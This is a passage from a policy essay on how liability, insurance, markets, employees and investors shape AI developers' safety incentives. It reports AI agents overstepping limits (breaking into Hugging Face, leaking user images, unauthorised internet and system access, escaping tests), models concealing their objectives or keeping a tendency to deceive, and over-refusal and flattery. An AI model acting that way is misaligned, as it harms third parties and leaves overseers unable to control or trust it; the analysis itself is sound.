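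| Assets claimants can reach | Chance of paid liability (q) | Company's expected gain from delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130bn | 0.3 | $0.5bn | Ships |
| $130bn | 1 | $1.4bn | Ships |
| $190bn | 1 | $2.0bn | Delays |
| More than $1tn | 0.3 | $1.6bn | Ships |
| More than $1tn | 1 | $5.1bn | Delays |

A company worth more than $1 trillion, as Anthropic was after its share sale in November 2026, could cover a $500 billion harm, so its decision about safety spending depends on how reliably courts make it pay. But a large enough harm makes any company judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages. If the harm were $5 trillion, a company with $1 trillion would spend up to about $10 billion to cut the risk by one percentage point, although the cut would be worth $50 billion to society.

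These figures treat a company's market value as money that victims could collect. Victims could collect more than the company's cash, because it can borrow or sell shares, and a bankruptcy court can give creditors the business itself. But they might be able to collect less than its market value, which consists largely of expected profits that the same disaster might wipe out. Suppose a $1 trillion company caused $500 billion of harm, and its value fell to $200 billion as customers left and governments shut down its models. Victims could then recover at most 40% of their losses.

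The shareholders would still lose the whole $1 trillion, most of it before any court ruled. In the formula, A falls to $200 billion but R, the business lost because of the harm, rises to $800 billion. The company then expects to gain $10 billion by waiting, so it waits. A collapse in value therefore hurts victims more than it weakens deterrence. Developers with little value to lose have the least to fear. An example is a company that is running out of money and needs one successful launch to survive.

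For some harms, the size of the company makes no difference. If a catastrophe kills everyone, or leaves no working courts, q is zero.

### Does negligence law help?

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives a company near insolvency a better reason to be careful than strict liability does. Precautions make bankruptcy less likely under either rule, but under negligence they may also let the company keep its assets if the disaster happens anyway.

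Suppose the delay in the example cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, and the company has $130 billion. Under strict liability, waiting saves it $1.4 billion. If a court would certainly treat the delay as reasonable care, waiting removes the entire 2% chance of losing $130 billion. That is worth $2.6 billion, or $2.7 billion with the $0.1 billion for lost business, so the company waits.

Ramakrishnan also imagines a developer with $5 billion that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. It can choose among three safety programmes, and he thinks negligence law would give it a significant incentive to adopt the two more expensive ones.

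| Programme | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Company's total expected cost if always liable | Total expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme. If courts would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company would switch, because it would pay $50 million and face no liability. But the comprehensive programme costs only $150 million more and prevents another $800 million of expected harm, so a court that applied the Hand formula correctly would require it. The company would then return to the basic programme and risk bankruptcy, because its expected cost would be $60 million, compared with $200 million for the comprehensive programme. It would choose the comprehensive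 programme only if it had more than $30 billion in assets. Negligence law therefore helps most when a company's assets are fairly large compared with the cost of care.

Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence law, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that better testing may save the company from ruin even if something goes wrong. Strict liability would remove that argument and leave more of the decision about testing to engineers and salespeople.

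### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for uninsurable risks before the catastrophe happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that a court can handle, the developer would pay for that harm and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk it had taken. In simplified form, the punitive award would be

e × U ÷ p

where U is the expected harm from the uninsurable risk, p is the chance of a smaller accident that leads to liability, and e is the extent to which preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk.

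Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm, U, is $10 billion. Suppose it also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident, and the same precautions prevent both equally well (e = 1). If the smaller accident happens, the award is $50 billion. Before launch, the company expects to pay 20% of that, or $10 billion, which equals U. If the precautions are only half as effective against the catastrophe as against the smaller accident, the award falls to $25 billion.

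Weil's proposal works only if small accidents are fairly common. If p were 2%, the award would be $500 billion, and the company might again be unable to pay. Weil accepts that the proposal would do little about dangers that give no warning.

Weil also recognises that developers might prevent the small accidents without making their models much safer. For example, a company could train a model not to repeat one embarrassing kind of deception while leaving its general tendency to deceive intact. The accidents that warn the public would then stop, but most of the risk would remain. Weil would therefore give e a lot of weight, so that a company pays large punitive damages only where the same precautions would reduce both risks. The principle is right, but someone would have to estimate e, and experts have little evidence about how today's accidents relate to a future catastrophe. A jury would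 also have to put a number on the catastrophe itself.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of incident Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but showed that OpenAI could lose control of its agents. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed.

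American courts could not easily award such damages now. They generally require malice or recklessness, and have no precedent for basing an award on a catastrophe that did not happen. A legislature could remove both obstacles, but the Constitution would still limit the awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the victim of a near miss lost $10 million, a $50 billion award would be 5,000 times as large.

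### Insurers as private safety inspectors

Insurance could add an outside check before a launch. An insurer that will have to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the developer's tests, charge more for risky plans and refuse cover if the developer skips a precaution. It may also correct the developer's optimism, because it earns nothing from the launch itself. That correction is weaker if the developer can choose among many insurers, since the one that most underestimates the risk will offer the lowest price.

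Insurers have improved safety in other industries. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and governments still base much of their fire law on its codes. Since 1959, car insurers have funded an institute whose crash tests have influenced how manufacturers design cars.

But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough insurance. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium for full cover on protecting others from losses that he could never have paid anyway. A law could make him buy it, but Shavell shows that compulsory insurance may make him more careful or less careful, depending on what the insurer can see. The first section's company illustrates this, if courts are perfect and premiums equal expected payouts:

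| Company's position | Expected gain from the $2bn delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $130bn in assets, no insurance | $1.4bn | Ships |
| Full insurance, and the insurer charges less if the company waits | $5.1bn | Delays |
| Full insurance, and the insurer cannot tell whether the company waited long enough | $0.1bn | Ships |

In the last row, the insurer pays for the disaster and the premium does not depend on the company's care, so only the threat of lost business gives the company a reason to be careful. Economists call this weakening of care moral hazard. An AI insurer could easily check whether a developer had waited a month, but would find it much harder to check whether the developer had spent that month looking for serious flaws.

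Insurers also need data on past losses to set a price. CSIS lists AI-related losses and claims ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. Insurers cannot calculate a useful average from such varied cases, and their records contain no catastrophe caused by a frontier model. Pricing is even harder when developers release a model only to selected users. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate such models.

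Even good data would not solve the problem of correlated losses. A fire insurer can cover thousands of houses because few of them burn on the same day. If thousands of businesses rely on one model, a single flaw could cause losses at all of them at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford one developer's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

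Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which CSIS discusses, found that it largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, enforced their security requirements unevenly, and often reimbursed ransom payments, which may have encouraged more attacks. CSIS replies that cyber insurers never had good ways to verify their customers' security, and that governments could help AI insurers do better by collecting data on incidents and licensing independent inspectors. This is plausible, but verification alone would not stop insurers from competing for customers by scrutinizing them less.

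### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by preparing to stop covering it. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a company's general liability policy (Insurance Journal, 2026). Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, such as libel, and the third excludes injury and damage from a company's products. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could remove the cover.

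State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April 2026, according to CSIS, and more than 60 insurers filed such requests that year. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG, for instance, said it had no plans to. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may charge more for AI risks instead, because broad exclusions would make their policies less attractive.

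Most existing policies don't mention AI. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that this could lead to disputes over claims. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most businesses had not checked their cover. The Insurance Services Office also confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

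A few specialists sell AI insurance. Munich Re agrees a target error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system does worse. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. These policies come closest to rewarding care, because the insurer often examines the system first. However, they mainly cover businesses that use AI, and their limits are far smaller than the harms that a frontier developer could not pay for.

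OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025), though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.06% of the $500 billion harm in the example. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. OpenAI also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own. A captive can set money aside for victims, but it does not provide an independent inspector, and the developer still bears its losses.

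Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company also told investors that a catastrophic incident could cost more than the insurance market can pay, and that it had promised to cover some losses without limit.

OpenAI has more reason to prevent a harm if it would have to pay a $1 billion judgment itself than if an insurer would pay, so a lack of insurance does not necessarily make developers careless. The exclusions may hurt its business customers more. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to such a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A clinic that paid $20,000 a year for a model and then faced a $5 million malpractice claim might find that neither its insurer nor OpenAI would pay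 most of it.

### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents, and companies would not build reactors without protection from ruin. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to 2065. The act caps what operators owe and requires them to arrange cover. In a major accident, operators also give up certain defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

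The cover has two layers. The operator of each site buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. With 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Above that, Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not committed a specific sum.

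The system gives victims a reliable source of money, but not enough for the worst cases. In 2016 Japan's government expected compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima plant to cost more than $100 billion. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that capping liability does not cap the harm. Victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the cap.

The cap also weakens deterrence. If the company in the first section had $130 billion but the law limited its liability to $16 billion, its expected gain from delay would fall from $1.4 billion to about $0.3 billion, even with perfect courts. A nuclear operator has even less incentive, because it shares the second layer equally with operators that did nothing wrong. American reactor safety depends mainly on a federal regulator that can refuse or suspend a licence, and on the operator's wish not to lose an expensive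 plant.

Sharing the cost does give nuclear operators a reason to watch one another. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they founded an institute that inspects every plant, and its grades affect what operators pay to insure their own property. AI developers could adopt a similar arrangement. If five companies each pledged $20 billion, they would have a $100 billion pool and a strong reason to object to a reckless rival. But they would have to show their competitors how they build and test models, and they might use safety complaints to slow each other down.

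CSIS also points out that an accident at one reactor happens in one known place, while a flaw in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in many industries. That would make it harder to decide which losses belonged to the same event. The nuclear approach therefore suits accidents during a developer's own tests better than failures spread across its customers.

### Should developers have to buy cover?

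The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. He expects insurers' scrutiny to force developers to invest more in safety. Weil would require insurance for training as well as release, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade any insurer to cover it would have to stop.

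CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop. Private insurers would pay for AI losses up to a set amount, and the government would pay for catastrophic losses above it. This would make insurance easier to buy, which is CSIS's main concern because it fears that businesses will avoid AI they cannot insure. But insurers would have less reason to worry about the largest harms. The government could reduce this problem by charging developers for the risk it takes on, but it would have to estimate a price that private insurers have been unable to set.

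Kierans and colleagues propose that a federal body certify developers' safety practices, with a cap on liability to encourage developers to take part. Developers would have to give up some secrecy to get the cap. Victims would gain only if certification prevented more harm than the cap left uncompensated.

The hardest choice is how much cover to require. A minimum of $300 million would require OpenAI to buy roughly what it reportedly had in 2025, while a minimum of $500 billion would stop every developer, because nobody sells that much cover. A law could let developers count their own assets towards the total, but this would favour the largest companies. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude firms whose activities are worthwhile. For example, a small developer might be able to pay for the expected harm from its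 model, say $5 million, but not the $1 billion that the worst accident would cost.

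## Customers, employees and rivals

A developer still has to find customers and keep its staff even if courts cannot make it pay and no insurer inspects it. Market discipline is the pressure on a developer when people who think it is unsafe deal with it less, or on worse terms. The first section's formula represents this pressure as R, the lost business. An R of $50 billion would have made the company delay its release.

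### How reputation can keep a firm honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would keep its promises about quality if no court enforced them. They assume that managers care only about money, and that once a firm has cheated one customer, every customer knows by the next period and never comes back. The firm can keep quality up and earn a profit of h in every period, which is worth h ÷ r today at an interest rate of r. Or it can secretly cut quality and earn a larger profit, c, once, which is worth c ÷ (1 + r). Honesty pays if

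c ÷ h < (1 + r) ÷ r

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 21 periods' honest profit.

If competition pushes prices down to cost, however, h is zero and every firm cheats. Customers can rely on a firm's reputation only if they pay it more than good quality costs to produce, so that it has something to lose. OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. By cheating, it would therefore risk profits it hopes to earn later, and a long price war could leave it with no prospect of earning them.

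Klein and Leffler acknowledge that customers have to pay a higher premium if they forget the cheating or if new customers arrive who haven't heard about it. If customers take five periods to discover the cheating, the firm collects c five times, and the 21 in the example falls to 4.6. If they take ten, it falls to 2.6.

The argument that market pressure keeps AI developers careful holds only if buyers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one, would themselves suffer from an accident, and can easily switch to another developer. Rivals must also not gain by being less careful.

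### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

The best evidence on who must be harmed before markets punish a company comes from other industries. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied companies that broke pollution rules. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, they examined 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured the change in each company's share price over the two days around the first press report. They then compared shareholders' losses with the company's fines, damages and clean-up costs. Any loss beyond those costs would suggest that investors expected customers and others to stop doing business with the company.

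An earlier study of 478 environmental violations found hardly any reputational loss. Companies lost about as much value as the legal penalties cost them. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with the same result and also found no significant reputational loss in more recent cases. The earlier study had documented fines for only 148 of the violations, and an average can hide a few companies that lost heavily, but the results were similar in both periods.

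Companies accused of fraud, by contrast, seem to lose far more value than legal penalties can explain. In 1993 Karpoff and Lott examined 132 cases of alleged or proven corporate fraud and attributed less than a tenth of the fall in value to legal penalties. In 2008 Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts, and estimated that the reputational loss was more than seven times the legal penalties. False accounts mainly harm investors, and a company needs investors again when it wants to raise money.

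These studies compare different offences and different companies, so something other than who was harmed might explain the gap. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo reduced that problem in 2017 by studying only firms that British financial authorities had penalised. They found that the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but found no such loss when it had harmed third parties.

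The evidence from product recalls is more mixed. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found in 1985 that shareholders of drug and car makers lost far more than the recalls directly cost. Three economists re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and found little effect on share prices. A large penalty therefore isn't guaranteed even when a company harms its own customers, and seems to be rare when it harms strangers.

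This suggests that the market may not restrain a developer whose model helps a criminal attack a hospital, since the hospital may never have been the developer's customer. A true catastrophe would be different because customers would fear for themselves and governments might shut the model down, but studies of ordinary pollution cases cannot measure that effect.

### What buyers can see

A buyer can judge a model's speed, price and coding skill within a day. Rare failures are much harder to observe, and customers usually learn of them from the developer. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI's agents made news for leaking 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users (Oreskovic 2026, *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*). By the next day, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations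 receive warnings*). Altman then promised to disclose further incidents, though none as severe (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

A business that chose a supplier in August could not have considered most of this. It also could not have fairly compared OpenAI with a rival that had published less, because a developer that looks harder for incidents, or reports more of them, will appear less safe.

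Large buyers can ask questions and negotiate, but they mostly ask for protection for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise business customers not to train models on their data by default, and both offer to cover some copyright claims. A bank has good reason to pay for data security, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model would help someone make a biological weapon.

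Buyers also tend to stay with their supplier. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders. In the previous year, 11% had changed supplier, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

### Users and revenue after OpenAI's incidents

ChatGPT reached 900 million users in February 2026 and took five more months to reach a billion (문, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, 2026). OpenAI reported the billion on 31 July (AFP, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026) and had reported 1.2 billion weekly users by 29 September (ПРАЙМ, *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026). Growth rose from about 20 million users a month to about 100 million after the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI may not have counted users in the same way each time, and a new model in September helped, but the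 figures show no sign of users leaving in large numbers.

Revenue is harder to interpret. The data company TickerTrends estimates OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth* (2026), it puts the figure at these levels:

| Date in 2026 | Estimated annualised revenue | Change since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
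| 27 August | $44.5bn | |
| 24 September | $50.4bn | +13.4% |
| 2 October | $55.2bn | +9.4% |
| 25 November | $56.3bn | +1.9% |

The estimate kept rising in the week when OpenAI's disclosures about the leaked images and other agent activity made headlines, and flattened only afterwards. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, gives a lower figure of about $50 billion for the end of November, about 20% below the company's internal target, but also reports that it had hardly changed in two months.

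Customers might have been reacting to the incidents, but Forlini points instead to strong competition and the poor reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI also says that its revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, when the break-in happened. GPT-6.2 came out in November, so it cannot explain why revenue was flat in October. OpenAI had expected to sell GPT-6.1 Astra that month but held it back as a precaution, which may account for some of the missing revenue. The shortfall is therefore not clear evidence that customers punished OpenAI for carelessness.

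For comparison, suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and keeps 40% of it after paying for computing. At a discount rate of 10%, that business is worth about $200 billion. R would be $50 billion only if a quarter of its customers left for good.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Customers reacted much more strongly to Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In early 2026 the Pentagon ended the relationship and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

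The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises court filings in which Anthropic's executives described the damage. They expected the company to lose more than $150 million a year in defence revenue immediately. The dispute had also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions, and one financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Sees Clients Step Back Following Government Ban* adds that a pharmaceutical company wanted to shorten its contract by ten months. The chief financial officer thought the total could reach several billion dollars in 2026. The executives were asking a court to block the label, so they had a strong incentive to stress the harm.

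Consumers turned to Anthropic just after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon in its place. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and Anthropic reported more than a million sign-ups a day the following week (Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Republic World (2026) cites data showing that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that its one-star reviews grew by 775%.

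Sign-ups are worth much less than contracts. If 5% of the seven million people who signed up in one week bought a $20 monthly plan, they would bring in $84 million a year, about half the defence revenue that Anthropic expected to lose immediately. People who left ChatGPT in protest did not necessarily choose a more careful company. Downloads of the Chinese app DeepSeek rose 20% in one day after OpenAI's deal, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026).

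Anthropic survived the dispute comfortably. Its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for its share sale, according to Particle News. Demand for its models was growing so fast that the dispute's effect can't be isolated. A smaller developer that depended on defence work might not have been able to keep its limits.

Besides taking its business elsewhere, the government could label a developer a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by doing so (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, which treated Anthropic's control over its safeguards as a risk. *Federal court says US government can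 label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block authorised uses.

### When customers want fewer safeguards

Ordinary customers also complain about safeguards. When Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it advertised that they refused harmless requests less often than earlier versions. That was an improvement, because a needless refusal protects nobody. But a developer that constantly hears about needless refusals and seldom about useful ones may loosen its rules too far.

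Customer pressure on OpenAI over GPT-4o has worked both for and against safety. In April 2025, complaints led the company to withdraw an update that made the model flatter users. But when OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 that August, many users missed its warmth, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Two weeks later the Raines sued over their son's conversations with GPT-4o. In October Altman acknowledged that new mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful or enjoyable for many people, and said OpenAI would relax them.

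Most of those users had no mental-health crisis, so the restrictions inconvenienced them without helping them. A company that counts complaints and cancellations will hear from them far more often than from the few people the restrictions protected.

### Employees pull both ways

Employees can see much that customers cannot, and developers compete hard to hire them. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Others had left with similar warnings, but this time important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by then the company had removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could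 not control their risks.

A resignation can alert the public, but it also removes a critic from the company. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, left in 2024, complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. If cautious people keep moving to the firm they trust most, that firm becomes more careful and the one they left becomes less so.

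Employees who stay can organise. In July 2026 more than 1,100 staff at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask their employers to slow down alone. Signing a collective letter is safer than complaining individually, although California's SB 53 now protects staff who work on critical safety risks from retaliation for reporting serious dangers.

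Owning shares gives the same employees a reason to stay quiet. An engineer with $5 million in company stock loses $250,000 if a delay cuts its value by 5%. In its exit paperwork, OpenAI once threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign even though he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it.

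Owning stock can also make employees more careful, because a disaster might make the stock worthless. This effect is weaker for people who can sell soon, or who expect any disaster to come years later. Employees also do not always side with the most cautious leaders, as OpenAI's staff revolt of November 2023 showed.

### The race argument

Developers often argue that holding back alone would only hand the market to someone less careful. Suppose two companies share a market that yields $20 billion in profit, and each must decide whether to wait three months for more tests. A company that ships while its rival waits takes $4 billion of the rival's profit. Shipping early also costs the company that does it $2 billion in expected lawsuits and lost business, and exposes outsiders to another $5 billion in expected harm that it will never pay for. The companies' profits, in billions of dollars,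 are:

| | B waits | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| **A ships** | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

A earns $2 billion more by shipping, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both ship and earn $8 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had waited. Outsiders bear $10 billion in expected harm.

But safety can be a selling point. If customers worth $3 billion in profit prefer a company that waited, a company that ships alone takes only $1 billion from its rival, less than its $2 billion in expected costs. Each company then does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Waiting becomes the better choice once these customers are worth more than $2 billion, or a tenth of the market.

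Whether enough customers will pay for safety depends on the danger. Businesses dislike agents that deceive them or exceed their instructions, and both faults were among OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Preventing such faults is nearly the same as improving the product, so a careful developer can charge for it. But few customers will pay extra to make an unreleased model less likely to escape from a test, because they cannot see the test and an escape would probably harm someone else.

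Real companies also choose repeatedly whether to wait, so each can reward the other's patience by waiting next time. That works for launches, which everyone can see, but hardly at all for secret training runs. A formal agreement would help, but American competition law makes companies wary of agreeing with rivals to hold back products. Mowshowitz finds one exception to Anthropic's reluctance to slow down alone: it will accept outside evaluators inside the company without waiting for others. In his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets its models to improve their successors.

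The race argument suits a company that already wants to release its product. It is strongest when a rival is close behind and has enough computing power to serve the customers who leave. A developer with a long lead can wait longer than the table implies.

### Pauses and restricted releases

In 2026 two developers gave up time or sales over safety on at least four occasions.

| Decision | What the company gave up | What came before |
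|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | General sale of the model | Its own finding that the model was unusually good at hacking |
| August: OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it meant to release | The Hugging Face break-in |
| September: OpenAI pauses training again | About 11 days of training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model's unauthorised access to the internet |
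| September: OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | An October launch | Poor results in its own tests; resignations and public warnings; California's investigation |

None of these decisions followed a fall in sales. OpenAI's estimated revenue was growing quickly in September, so customers could have influenced it only if it feared what they might do later. Before both training pauses, the company had lost control of its own systems, which gave it a selfish reason to stop. Outside pressure was also building. The second pause came amid revelations, described in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026), that its agents had been active on American government websites.

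Employees may have had more influence on the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Coxon had resigned from a rival less than three weeks earlier, and his warning covered the whole industry. But there were other pressures in the same few weeks, and OpenAI's public explanation was about the tests.

Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview is better evidence of restraint without outside pressure. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. According to the site anintent, Fortune reported that Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking. Ordinary customers had not used it, so they could not have complained, and no accident had forced Anthropic to act.

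The restriction probably cost Anthropic little, though. Demand was already straining its supply of computing power, so the company might not have been able to serve many more customers. The announcement also advertised how capable the model was. In June, about two months later, the company put a model of the same class on general sale with extra safeguards.

An earlier decision hurt Anthropic's business more. The company finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and, by its own account, held it back partly because it feared starting a race. No lawsuit or public incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic had no customers to lose, so its founders' convictions are the most likely cause. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and it had an estimated 100 million users by the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

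## Investors, disclosure and share prices

Frontier developers need outside money to pay for computing, which gives investors some power over them. Investors can pay less for a reckless company's shares or charge more interest on its loans. They can also vote at shareholder meetings, and sue if a false statement costs them money.

Investors mostly care about harm that comes back to the company. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst describes how an accident with AI agents could hurt Anthropic's shareholders, for example through legal liability, tighter regulation or lost trust among business customers. If victims don't sue, regulators do nothing and customers stay, investors have little reason to value the shares less.

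### How a risk affects a price

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion skips a test, and skipping it adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would destroy the company. Its shareholders lose $1 billion in expected value, or 0.1% of the share price. Investors usually don't know about the skipped test. Even if they did, and priced the risk perfectly, nobody could see the loss in the share price, because shares in fast-growing technology companies often move by 2% in a day.

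The share price also leaves out most of the harm from a disaster. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, just as a judgment-proof company can lose no more than its assets, so the shares would fall by the same 0.1% whether the disaster cost outsiders $1 trillion or $20 trillion.

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to be cautious, because they share the losses from a gamble but not the extra profit. But on a one-year, $10 billion loan, a lender that expected to recover nothing after a disaster would need only $10 million more in interest to cover the added risk. That would do little to deter a developer that could earn $2 billion by launching early.

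### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's list is still unusually long. It is more than four times as long as Meta's was and nearly 40% longer than that of the quantum computing company Quantinuum (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

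Anthropic warns investors in its filing that safety may cost them money. Sharma notes that the company says its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use. Mowshowitz reads the filing as an admission that Anthropic does not fully maximise profit, but thinks the company plays down both the danger and how much it would pay to avoid that danger.

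Speaking up about safety can also cost a company money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic fears its public positions could lead to investigations, rules that officials apply selectively, and worse treatment over government contracts or staff visas. The company expects to continue its political advocacy anyway. An investor who cares only about returns would see these risks as a reason to want less advocacy.

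According to Mills, Anthropic also acknowledges that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that their abilities may grow faster than its safety measures. It discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. That would make it hard for investors to price the risk.

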